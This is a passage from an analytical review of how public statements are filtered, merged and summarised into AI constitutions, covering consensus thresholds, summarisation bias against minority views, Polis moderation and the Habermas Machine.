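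Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by matching the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, rather than by deciding how much agreement a rule needs. They counted 95 ideas in that constitution. Two people then independently split the public's statements into ideas and settled their differences by consensus. The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 different ideas, which put the cutoff at a score of about 0.723. They wanted a constitution of similar length and density to reduce the risk that training would fail and to make the two models comparable. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point, and that they could have chosen another threshold or matched the number of rules instead.

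How finely the two readers split the statements therefore helped to decide which ones got in. "The AI should be kind, honest, and helpful" could count as three ideas or as one remark about good character. Splitting it three ways uses up the 95 places sooner, and statements further down the ranking miss out. Treating two statements as the same idea has the opposite effect, because the second one uses up no place and leaves room for another. (If the readers split Anthropic's rules just as finely, the target would have risen too, which offsets some of this. It wouldn't offset all of it unless both lists were equally dense and repetitive.)

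Many statements also scored close to the cut-off, and those that just missed it were not fringe views. About 113 of the 275 statements passed. A statement with the median score of 0.70 failed, even though that score could mean nearly 84 per cent agreement in both groups.

### How repeats and joins affect selection

Because the score uses shares instead of counts, dividing an idea's votes among several versions doesn't lower their scores, but it does make each score less certain. An average statement had 139 votes, perhaps 90 from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. With so few votes, a statement whose true score is 0.70 would pass the cut-off by luck about one time in three.

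If contributors submit five versions of the idea, each with the same true score and a different set of voters, the chance that at least one passes is about 87 per cent. If the moderators merged the five before the vote and pooled the votes, the chance would be about 17 per cent. Selecting statements before merging them therefore favours ideas that many people submitted, even when those ideas have no more support than an idea with a single version. The moderators removed some duplicates before the vote, which must have reduced this advantage, but the merge table shows that many remained.

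Repeats can also change the opinion groups. Five copies of a divisive statement count five times when principal components analysis is used to find the largest differences, so that one issue can have more influence on the map.

Joining causes a different problem, because a joined statement can lose supporters from each half. Suppose statements A and B each have 90 per cent agreement in group 1 and 85 per cent in group 2. Each scores 0.765 and passes. If people accept the joined statement only when they accept both halves, its support is between 80 and 90 per cent in group 1 and between 70 and 85 per cent in group 2, so its score is between 0.56 and 0.765. If opinions on A and B are unrelated, the score is about 0.59, well below the cut-off. The joined statement passes only if at least four-fifths of the people who reject A also reject B.

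A vote on the joined version of A and B would show if it lacked enough support, but a developer who held only that vote would then lose both statements, even if nearly everyone wanted one of them. A sensible fallback would be to keep A and B as separate rules whenever the joined version fails.

### What the vote left out

Huang and colleagues give examples of statements that did not become rules. Four had low overall agreement: that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that it should not give advice, that it should be an ordained minister, and that it should have emotion. Losing a vote is more transparent than being lost in a bad merge, since anyone can see that somebody proposed these positions and too few people agreed.

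Two more statements failed because the opinion groups disagreed. One would have the AI put the collective or common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both as seed statements to cover a range of views.

Leaving out both statements is even-handed, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between them. The final constitution has one rule about encouraging the common good and another about respecting human autonomy. Suppose a care worker with a cough can't afford to miss a shift and asks whether to go in. Urging them to stay home fits the first rule, while explaining the risks and leaving the choice to them fits the second. The excluded statements addressed which of these should take priority, and without them the feedback model has to choose.

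The same thing happened to most of the eight seeds, out of 21, that Huang and colleagues had marked as potentially controversial. Seven have no clear counterpart among the 75 rules: the two about collective and individual interests, and others on marginalised communities, historical injustice, free speech, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. The eighth, about conspiracy theories, resembles a final rule. A score that rewards agreement will remove the topics on which people disagree, which are also the topics where a chatbot most needs guidance.

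Some very vague statements became rules in the constitution, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities". These rules are hard to object to, but it is unclear what they require.

### Chain of Alignment: a lower threshold and a second vote

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) give the rule about good qualities as an example of a rule that moves power from the public to the model applying it, because deciding which answer has the most good qualities is itself a value judgement. They propose that the public choose objectives, meaning the outcomes and values it wants, and that experts then write precise rules for achieving them.

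They tested this with chatbot questions about mental health, about 600 members of the US public and seven mental health experts. In a first round on Remesh, around 300 people wrote more than 1,000 statements. Konya and colleagues estimated each statement's support in many segments of the population, including segments by age, religion, party and income, and scored it by its support in the least favourable one:

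score(*s*) = min(support in segment 1, support in segment 2, ...)

Statements went forward if their minimum agreement across segments was above about 50 per cent. This rule admits some statements that the 2023 method would exclude. A statement with 60 per cent agreement in one group and 95 per cent in the other passes because its minimum is 60 per cent, but the product of the two is 0.57, which is below the 2023 cut-off. The minimum also works better with many segments, because adding another segment with the same support doesn't change it. Under the product, a statement with 90 per cent agreement in each of 20 segments would score only 0.12.

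The protection for small segments is weaker than it looks, because only about ten people voted on each statement and a program predicted everyone else's votes. Hispanic people made up 6 per cent of the sample, so on average fewer than one of those ten voters was Hispanic. The estimate of Hispanic support therefore came mostly from predicted votes. Hafid and colleagues note that Remesh's predictions rely partly on embeddings, which often place a statement close to its opposite, so some predicted votes may be the opposite of how the person would have voted.

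GPT-4 then extracted the distinct ideas from the statements that had passed and rewrote them as objectives. The experts improved the wording in a workshop. A minority's condition could easily have passed the 50 per cent threshold and still been lost at either stage.

Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Konya and colleagues then put the finished objectives to another 300 or so members of the public, partly to catch anything that GPT-4 or the experts had distorted. They kept an objective if more than 75 per cent of people supported it overall and more than 66 per cent did so in every segment, thresholds they admit are "somewhat arbitrary". The final sets of objectives each had 96 to 98 per cent support overall, and at least 92 per cent in the least favourable segment.

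These figures are good evidence that the merged wording was acceptable, but weaker evidence that nothing was missing, because people who vote on a finished list can only judge the objectives on it.

The public also did not vote on the rules. One objective for high-risk conversations is that the user avoids impulsive actions. An accompanying expert rule discourages unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to break up with their partner. A person who has escaped a violent relationship might support the objective and still want a chatbot to tell a user in danger to leave. Konya and colleagues argue that people agree on objectives more easily than on policies because agreeing on an objective doesn't require agreeing about what works. That seems right, but some of the disagreement may have moved into the rules, where only the experts could settle it.

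### OpenAI's August 2025 exercise

OpenAI chose changes to its rule document, the Model Spec, without a public vote on the proposals. Participants ranked four answers, and a language model ranked the same answers according to the document. OpenAI found that people agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time, and that the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The company then looked for changes that would reduce the largest disagreements.

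In the automated version of this search, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought the document's rankings closer to the crowd's. A change that pleased 15% of people and displeased the other 85% would normally reduce this agreement, so the program would discard it. OpenAI concentrated on shared preferences. It lists disagreement among participants as a subject for future research and accepts that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

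Wide support was also not enough for a proposal to succeed, because OpenAI's staff reviewed the proposals and rejected or postponed some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary of the exercise, lists more tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults as two that had support among participants. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for the review. Participants considered one question to the chatbot at a time, and someone who likes a persuasive political message tailored to one voter may not have thought about what happens when a campaign produces ten million of them. However, OpenAI didn't put that argument to the participants and ask again, and it concedes that it may have misread their views.

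### The case for consensus

The best defence of all three projects is that a chatbot needs some default behaviour that serves everyone who hasn't asked for something else. If a developer adopts a rule that one opinion group wants and another detests, the second group has to live with it. Leaving the rule out at least imposes nothing on them. People also agree on many statements. Huang and colleagues measured how divided people were on each one, and the typical result corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes.

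A minority can also do without its own rule if users can change the default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. For example, the chatbot has a default against abuse, but it will generally mock a user who asks it to. On this view, developers should require the widest agreement for hard rules and can accept less for defaults.

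This is a strong argument against imposing a minority's rule on everyone, but a weaker one for leaving the minority's position out of the document. Users have to know that a default exists before they can ask for something different, and OpenAI itself calls defaults "powerful". People also can't override a default in someone else's conversation, which the target of a harassing message would need to do.

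Leaving out a disputed rule also doesn't make the chatbot neutral, since it still has to answer the care worker. OpenAI similarly argues that if the only rule is to be helpful and safe, people have nothing specific to debate and the model makes the decisions. It says the Model Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". By that standard, a developer who drops the statements about collective welfare and individual liberty should at least record that the public split over them and say which value the chatbot will favor when the two conflict.

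## Experiments on how language models summarise disagreement

Replacing twenty statements with one rule is much the same task for a language model as summarising twenty comments in a sentence. Researchers have tested summarising far more often than merging, using tweets, reviews, news articles and people's answers to policy questions. In most of these experiments, the summaries represented less common views less well than common ones, but the differences tend to be small and depend on the definition of a minority.

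### From authors to opinions

Early studies of fairness in summaries looked at whose words a program had selected. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2019) grouped social media users by attributes such as gender, race and political leaning. They counted a summary as fair if each group's share of it was close to its share of the original posts, and found that summarising programs under-represented minority groups. This kind of test needs personal details that contributors may not want to give. It also can't detect the loss of a group's less common opinions, because a summary can quote the right number of women and still quote only women who agree with one another.

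Huang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity*, compared opinions instead of authors. (This is a different Huang from the one who led the work on the public constitution.) They took 178 sets of about 20 tweets on pandemic topics such as face masks, and had several programs summarise each set. A classifier then labelled every tweet and every sentence of the summary as for, against or neutral. They compared the stances in the tweets with those in the summary using

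F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the summary's stances that occur in the tweets and *R* is the share of the tweets' stances that occur in the summary. Suppose 18 of 22 tweets support masks, two oppose them and two are neutral. A summary that only supports masks includes one of the three stances, so *P* is 1, *R* is 1/3 and the score is 0.5. One added sentence against masks raises the score to 0.8.

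Summaries with higher cosine similarity to the average embedding of their tweets did not reliably cover more of the stances. In the example, 18 of the 22 tweets pull the average towards support, so a summary that leaves out the other four can still be very close to it. Checking a merged rule by its average similarity to the original statements would have the same problem.

The test has only three labels, though, so it cannot record conditions. "Wear a mask indoors but not outdoors" counts as support, and the test does not penalise a summary that drops the second half.

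### DeliberationBank and its judge

In the largest study of the problem, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues asked people whether a summary represented them. They collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the country. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed the participant's life.

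Five language models summarised batches of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, then wrote their own opinion on the question and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. Zhu and colleagues call the combined opinions and ratings DeliberationBank.

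The researchers used 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of judgements to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict such judgements. It takes the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and scores the summary from 0 to 1 on each of the four qualities. Each prediction takes about 0.03 seconds, so researchers can check a summary against a thousand opinions one by one, which would be slow and expensive with human raters.

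Zhu and colleagues then tested 18 models as summarisers, from the very small open model Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They told each model to write an overall summary of the comments, using percentages for any statistics. The instruction contained nothing about minority views, so the results show what the models do by default. The models' average scores across the four qualities ranged from 0.55 to 0.62.

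Scores rose as the batches grew from 10 opinions to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models fail to make use of larger batches. The result could also be read more favourably, because if a summary represents the average person as well in a batch of 300 as in a batch of 100, it serves three times as many people.

### Two tests of minority opinions

For the minority tests, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on AI in daily life. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. They counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and grouped "not sure" answers with "no". Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question, and the judge scored how well the summary represented each one.

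In the second test, a program embedded the opinions and picked out the outliers, whose embeddings lay far from the others. It did not use what participants thought about their own position. As a control, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with randomly chosen groups of the same size.

One step on the five-point rating scale that people used equals only 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the gaps are larger than they look. The step is this small because Zhu and colleagues extended the rating scale to run from −1 to 7, to make room for the comparisons between summaries. The last column of the table converts the gaps into rating steps, but only roughly, because the judge was also trained on the comparisons.

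| Group, compared with everyone else | Gap in score | Gap in rating steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who thought their view unusual, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| People who thought their view unusual, AI in daily life | about 0.02 | about 0.2 |
| Opinions with unusual content, same two questions | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Opinions with unusual content, all ten questions | 0.036 | 0.3 |
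| Random groups of the same size | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

A gap of 0.6 steps would result if 60% of people in the minority rated a summary "partially represented" where similar people in the majority would have chosen "mostly represented". It is also about as large as the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models. The gaps for the other groups would result if 15% to 30% of people chose a rating one step lower. These losses are real, but they don't amount to erasure, because most minority opinions probably left some trace in the summaries.

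The random groups show how large a gap chance alone would produce. Zhu and colleagues point out that the gap across all ten questions is 34 times the random one, but the random gap should be close to zero, so almost any real difference would be many times larger. The consistency across models is more informative. For opinions with unusual content, every model had an average gap between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a better model from this list would hardly have helped.

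Zhu and colleagues think the tariff gap was larger because fewer participants placed themselves in the minority there, which made their opinions easier to overlook. The type of question may also matter. An opinion on tariffs is mostly a position for or against them, so a summary that leads with the opposite position represents it badly. But someone who believes their experience of AI is unusual may still describe common uses, such as emails and recipes.

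### Why the two minorities hardly overlap

Fewer than 10 per cent of people belonged to both minorities. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they calculated this percentage, but the overlap is close to what chance would produce. If each group had 100 members out of 1,000 and membership in one were unrelated to membership in the other, ten people would be in both. That is 10 per cent of either group, or about 5 per cent of the 190 people in the two combined.

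The tests measure different things. A participant might write that tariffs will bring factory jobs back and believe that most of the country disagrees. The program would treat this opinion as ordinary, because many others write about factory jobs, including people who expect tariffs to destroy them, and embeddings often place opposite statements close together. Another participant might oppose tariffs because they have raised the price of the violin strings she sells. She would answer "no" because she assumes, perhaps rightly, that most people oppose tariffs too, but the program would flag her as an outlier because nobody else mentioned violins.

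Neither test measures how many people hold a view, which determines whether it is a minority position in a rule set. The participant who supports tariffs may be wrong about what most people think. Or he may be right about the country but wrong about the 1,000 people the summary covers, because the question was about everyone in the United States. The violin seller may hold the most common stance for a rare reason.

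A developer who wants to protect minority views when merging statements therefore has to decide which kind of minority to protect. Flagging outliers for a human reader would catch the statement about violin strings but miss most of the people who feel outvoted. Asking contributors whether their view is unusual would find many of those people, but not someone who doesn't know their need is rare. The former prisoners who wanted a chatbot to put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer might well have considered that common sense. A developer needs votes to find a rare view that sounds like everyone else's, or needs someone to read the statements and count the stances and conditions in them.

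### How far to trust the scores

The judge's scores for representation correlated at 0.50 with people's own ratings, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. This correlation is moderate, but higher than those of the alternatives Zhu and colleagues tried, including GPT-5, which reached 0.42 after seeing five examples. Part of the unexplained variation must come from the participants, since two people with nearly the same opinion can rate the same summary differently.

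A noisy judge can still measure the average of a large group well, because errors in both directions cancel out. The near-zero gaps for random groups suggest that the errors mostly did cancel. But errors that depend on how unusual an opinion is would not. The judge learned from 3,600 people, few of whom are likely to have written about anything like violin strings, so it may give unfamiliar opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. The random groups can't rule this out because they consist mainly of ordinary opinions. This doubt applies most to the test that selected opinions for their unusual content, and less to the people who thought their view unusual, since most of them wrote about ordinary things.

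Any text much shorter than its sources will cover common content better than rare content, even if a careful person writes it. Measuring how much of the loss of rare content is specific to language models requires comparing their summaries with summaries written by people.

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, avoided noisy human ratings by building summaries whose coverage they already knew. Annotators marked the main points in political articles, and the researchers assembled 370 summaries that included some of the points and left out others. A language model's coverage scores correlated at 0.71 with the true share of points included. This is encouraging for automatic checks, but the task was easier because each point was either in the summary or not. Zhu's participants had to decide whether a text did justice to what they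 thought.

### Does the order of the statements matter?

If a model gives most weight to the start of a list, contributors who write early would have an advantage when it merges their statements. The first version of Zhu and colleagues' study reported sensitivity to input order.

The revised version doesn't support the claim. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on each of the two questions, and plotted the representation scores by position in the list. The scores varied without a consistent pattern, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that position is not a major source of bias in their setting.

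Order does seem to matter for longer and more connected texts. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that five models under-represented speakers from the middle of a debate when they summarised it in one go. Summarising the debate in parts and then combining them fixed this, but it did not fix a bias against speakers of languages with less training text. That bias remained even when the models received official translations. A developer can easily guard against order effects in a list of short statements by shuffling it and running the merge again, but this would not help contributors who wrote in a less common language.

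### Newer studies, and some that disagree

Zhu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, which stronger models have since replaced. Studies from 2026 show mixed results on whether better models solve the problem.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, had models summarise critics' film reviews. For about 40 per cent of the films, critics took opposite sides on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. GPT-5 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reflected these disagreements reasonably well when they combined the reviews themselves, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. This suggests that majority bias depends partly on a model's ability. The result may not extend to public input, because film critics usually state their verdicts plainly and their reviews all cover much the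 same aspects.

Larger models, however, don't seem to guarantee fairer summaries. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 open models on sets of news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. Within each family of models, a medium-sized one usually gave the fairest summaries across five measures. Like Zhu and colleagues, they found that the order of the articles had no significant effect.

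Their models also tended to under-represent centrist views and over-represent partisan ones. So the losers aren't always the smaller group, and a mild or qualified position can lose out to a more sharply worded one. Among the invented statements on medical advice, "give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor" is the qualified one. (The evidence is indirect, since one program labelled the politics of each sentence in the summaries and the labels for the articles came from ratings of their publishers.)

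The clearest contrary finding comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements of common ground for small groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the system's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After participants criticised those statements, the revised versions gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

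*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes how the system's developers measured this. They embedded every opinion and the winning statement, then used regression to estimate which mixture of the opinions best reproduced the statement's embedding. Since embeddings capture topic better than stance, a statement that discussed the minority's concerns and then rejected them could still get a high minority weight. But the later shift towards the minority is hard to attribute to an error in the method, because the same method had found proportional weights before the critiques. A model that receives critiques from the people it has misrepresented may well do better than one that summarises only once, and none of Zhu and colleagues' models received any.

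*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares the general quality of summaries by people and by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human raters scored the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, but found those by GPT and Claude more coherent. Though the test did not look at minority views, it shows that a more coherent summary can also leave more out. This is a reason not to judge a merged rule by how well it reads.

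Changing the prompt or the input can also help. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) made summaries fairer by prompting models to consider how often each opinion occurred. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) recommends balancing the opinions before giving them to a model.

### From summaries to rules

Limited space constrains both summarising disagreement and merging value statements. *In your own words* (2026), a survey study, used a program to reduce people's free-text descriptions of their identity to 32 themes. The researchers then read 100 responses on each aspect of identity and looked for ideas the themes had missed. Most of the missing ideas occurred in only 1 to 10 per cent of responses. Some were combinations, such as answers about gender that also discussed sexual orientation. Doubling the number of themes to 64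 captured finer distinctions but produced more repeats. Anyone who fixes the length of a rule set in advance faces the same trade-off, and requests that combine a common topic with a rare circumstance are especially easy to lose.

A summary can report a disagreement in a way that a rule usually can't. "Most people wanted the AI to be careful with medical advice, but some wanted it to help those who cannot see a doctor" is a fair summary of both views, and each side would probably rate it highly. It wouldn't work as a rule for choosing between two answers about paracetamol, because it doesn't settle which view applies. The writer of a rule has to turn the minority's view into a condition or an exception, or leave it out. A model that does well in Zhu and colleagues' test could therefore still fail at merging value statements.

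A summary can also be unfair to a view it includes by giving it too little weight. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, give the example of a hotel where 40 per cent of guests complain about noise. If a program first retrieves the reviews that best match a question and a model then summarises only those, the complaints can disappear before the model starts writing. They compared ways of choosing the reviews. A method that matched the proportions of opinion produced answers that better reflected how common each view was than a method that spread the selection across opinions. The two methods did about equally well at getting every view mentioned.

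Proportional representation makes less sense for rules than for summaries. If 15 per cent of contributors want an exception for people who cannot see a doctor, the chatbot should apply it either whenever that circumstance arises or never, not in 15 per cent of conversations or to 15 per cent of those people. For a conditional rule, stating the condition in full matters more than giving the rule a proportional share of the text.

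The rating scale in DeliberationBank is too coarse to show whether a summary kept a condition. Its second-highest answer, "mostly represented", covers summaries that include most of the information but miss a minor nuance. A participant who reads quickly could give that rating to a summary that omits the words "to people who cannot see a doctor", and the judge would learn to do the same. In a rule, those words determine which answer the feedback model prefers.

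Other differences make merging easier than summarising. A rule set is a list, so an unusual statement can keep its own line, while a summary has to fit everything into a few paragraphs. A model that merges near-duplicates also receives a handful of similar statements at a time instead of 1,000 opinions. If the earlier grouping has kept opposing and conditional statements apart, each group contains little disagreement for the model to remove. The gaps that Zhu and colleagues measured could therefore be larger or smaller than those in a merged rule set, and there is no sound way to estimate one from the other.

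A developer could not simply run DeliberationJudge on a set of rules to check how well they represent people's views. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its rank correlation with people's ratings of representation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 (rank correlation compares orderings instead of the scores themselves). Statements about how an AI should behave would also be a new topic, and the judge has never scored rules.

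## Deliberation platforms and tools that write consensus statements

In most of those experiments, the people whose opinions were summarized were not shown the summary. Deliberation platforms can show it to them, because participants are often still involved when their input is condensed. Some platforms, such as Polis, filter what people write and let them vote on what remains. Other tools have a language model write one statement for the whole group. Both approaches can lose a minority position, but at different points in the process.

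### Rejecting duplicates on Polis

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, advises conveners (the people who run a conversation) to reject duplicate comments because every repeat uses up participants' time. For example, its *Moderation* page says that a convener who has already accepted "We need better traffic management" should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". But a resident who thinks a new bypass has solved the problem could agree with the second comment and disagree with the first. The page also says to accept comments that differ subtly in meaning, but conveners can only do this if they notice the difference. Participants never learn whether their comment was accepted, which makes it hard for them to object.

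The same page sensibly advises conveners to reject a comment that contains two ideas and resubmit each idea separately, because a vote on the whole comment can't show which part people liked. In 2023, Huang and colleagues did the reverse by joining statements that people had voted on separately.

Some conveners also edit comments. According to the University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* page, moderators may split comments, reword them to make them easier to vote on, and remove factual claims they can't easily verify. If a student writes that night buses should run later because two people were attacked while walking home, moderators might publish only the request for later buses. The reason is lost, but participants at least vote on the edited wording, so it has its own support figures.

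*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the records of 119 Polis conversations. In the 112 that could be sorted by type, conveners rejected 45 per cent of the roughly 37,000 statements participants submitted, though a few very large conversations dominate that figure. The median rejection rate was 14 per cent in conversations where participants could get through nearly all the statements, and 30 per cent in those where they could not. The records don't give reasons for rejection, so nobody can tell how many of the rejected statements were duplicates.

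Some statements received votes before the convener rejected them. These drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than other statements in the same conversation. Most of the difference came from "pass" votes, and the increase in disagreement was not statistically significant, so conveners don't seem to be removing statements mainly because people oppose them. That is somewhat reassuring, but people also pass on statements about needs they know nothing about, and the comparison leaves out statements rejected before anyone saw them.

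Gelauff also checked whether conveners merged statements. Polis has no edit button, so a convener who wants to reword a statement has to reject it and submit a new one. Of the new convener statements that closely resembled earlier participant statements, 98.4 per cent resembled only one. Gelauff found no sign that conveners combined whole sets of statements. So on Polis, a minority's wording is more likely to disappear through rejection than through merging.

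Rejecting a statement can also affect the opinion groups, because Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it forms the groups. The groups also depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the number changed in 42 of 112 conversations and rose in 33 of those. A group that Polis never separated from a larger one gets no protection from group-aware consensus.

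### Letting the program deal with repeats

In 2023, Small, Vendrov and colleagues from the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic argued that moderators should remove only abusive comments and leave duplicates in place (*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*). They had seen moderators reject reasonable positions that challenged the framing of a conversation. Judging duplicates is also the slowest part of moderation, and moderators are inconsistent about what counts as one because the threshold is blurry. The researchers expected marginalised people to lose most, because a moderator may prefer a more "palatable" phrasing of what they said. The Computational Democracy Project's moderation page still recommends rejecting duplicates.

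Small and colleagues admit that if every version is kept, participants may tire of voting on rephrasings and leave before they reach a less common topic. They wanted the routing program, which decides what each participant sees next, to solve this by spacing out similar comments. When they tried embeddings for this, a statement and its negation had almost identical embeddings, a problem Cao later measured. They suggested using votes or a language model to tell the two apart.

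The routing program has its own effect on minorities. Gelauff reconstructed the weight it gives to each statement:

priority = [(1 − *p*)(*E* + 1) *a* (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

*S* is the number of votes so far. The program calculates *p*, roughly the share of passes, and *a*, roughly the share of agreements, by adding 1 to each count and dividing by *S* + 2. *E* is large for statements that separate the opinion groups, and the last bracket gives new statements more weight. The program then draws the next statement at random according to these weights.

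When two statements have 20 votes each and the same *E*, one that 19 people agreed with has 100 times the weight of one that 19 people disagreed with. A high *E* can offset some of this gap when the less popular statement's supporters vote together as a group.

Passes lower a statement's weight even more. Suppose the first five people to see a statement about parole officers know nothing about parole and pass. Then 1 − *p* and *a* are both 1/7, whereas they would both be 6/7 if all five had agreed. A statement with five agreements therefore has 1,296 (36²) times the weight of the parole statement, even if *E* is the same. Former prisoners who join later will probably never see the parole statement, so they can't vote for it.

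This formula was in use from 2018 until March 2025, so it presumably applied to the 2023 public constitution. A bug then made all statements equally likely until July 2026, when the formula came back into use. Equal likelihood is arguably better for a developer who wants to hear about rare needs.

### A pilot with Claude in 2023

Small and colleagues also tested a language model on a finished conversation from 2018, in which about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, had discussed how to improve the area. An early version of Claude summarised the comments and votes in batches, then merged the batch summaries. One of the resulting summaries said that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without saying what those comments were. A newer version could read all the comments at once, and its summaries were clearer about which group held which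 position.

The researchers then gave Claude one of the early summaries and asked it for new statements that were likely to win consensus. One of its six answers began, "Access to healthcare and economic opportunity are important for any community," although the summary described views on healthcare and economics as mixed. When Claude later read the full set of comments, it reported that one group supported affordable healthcare options and a higher minimum wage while the other opposed both. Claude's statement was general enough to hide this dispute, and if it were used as a rule for an AI, it would have the same fault as "be careful with medical advice".

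Nobody in Bowling Green voted on the six statements. Small and colleagues acknowledge that only a live conversation could show whether people agreed with them. They also had Claude vote on the original comments and found that its votes were closer to the more progressive group's. Current models may lean differently, but the check takes little effort, and a developer could run it on any model before letting it write merged statements.

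In *Computing consensus*, a study in linguistic anthropology, Connor (2026) argues that widely acceptable, generic statements like these create "illusions of consensus". Connor criticizes Polis itself on the same grounds, citing, among other evidence, a Dutch civic association that stopped using the platform after one trial. The association's leader could see no connection between the statements Polis had labelled consensus.

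The criticism seems fair for the statements Claude wrote but weaker for ordinary Polis results. Those consist of participants' own sentences and each group's votes, and as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, they show how participants disagree instead of reducing the disagreement to one statement. A rule set can also contain sentences that are unrelated to one another. Polis's reports may still not be the best choice. Gelauff describes a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary produced with a method from voting theory than by the one from Polis.

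### Reports that sort claims

Other tools begin with long answers instead of short statements. *Talk to the City*, an open-source program, uses language models to group similar arguments from surveys or interviews. Its newer version splits each answer into "atomic" claims and sorts them into topics and subtopics, according to the *tttc-turbo documentation*. Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, also sorts statements into topics and uses a language model to summarise them.

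Splitting an answer helps when it contains several separate ideas, but can distort the answer when one part limits another. If someone writes that an AI should give medical advice, but only when the user cannot see a doctor, a program might record the first half as a separate claim. The report would then count this person as supporting medical advice in general.

Talk to the City reports list the most common claims first, so a rare claim can stay in the report but go unread, particularly if a developer takes rules from the top of the list. Weights & Biases' *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes an extension that sorts by controversy instead. A language model proposes statements that seem to divide the speakers, and the report shows who would agree and who would not. Sorting this way would move a disagreement between two large camps, such as those for and against medical advice, up the list. It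 would help a small minority less if controversy depends on how evenly people split, because a 95 to 5 split would also rank near the bottom.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The Habermas Machine takes a different approach and asks people to correct what the model wrote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Science* in 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how discussion can lead to mutual understanding. It works with groups of up to five people, in these steps:

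1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the top four.
5. The participants rank those four themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
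6. Each participant writes a critique of the winner.
7. The first model drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the group ranks the best of them.
8. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes.

The voting rule deals with near-duplicates without merging them. Many of the drafts will resemble one another, and counting only first choices would split the vote among similar ones. Suppose three people want "be careful with medical advice" and two want "never give medical advice". If the three careful supporters each prefer a different version of their statement, each version gets one vote and "never" wins with two. The Schulze method, which the developers used, compares the drafts in pairs. Every careful version beats "never" by three to two, so one of them wins. When no draft beats all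 the others, the method compares chains of pairwise wins. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* reports that the developers chose the method because it keeps similar drafts from splitting the vote, a property known as independence of clones.

Independence of clones doesn't protect minorities as such. A statement that three out of five people prefer to every alternative will win, however much the other two dislike it. An earlier version of the system could instead choose the statement whose lowest rating from any group member was highest. But according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay by Tessler and colleagues, people can gain influence under this kind of scoring by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

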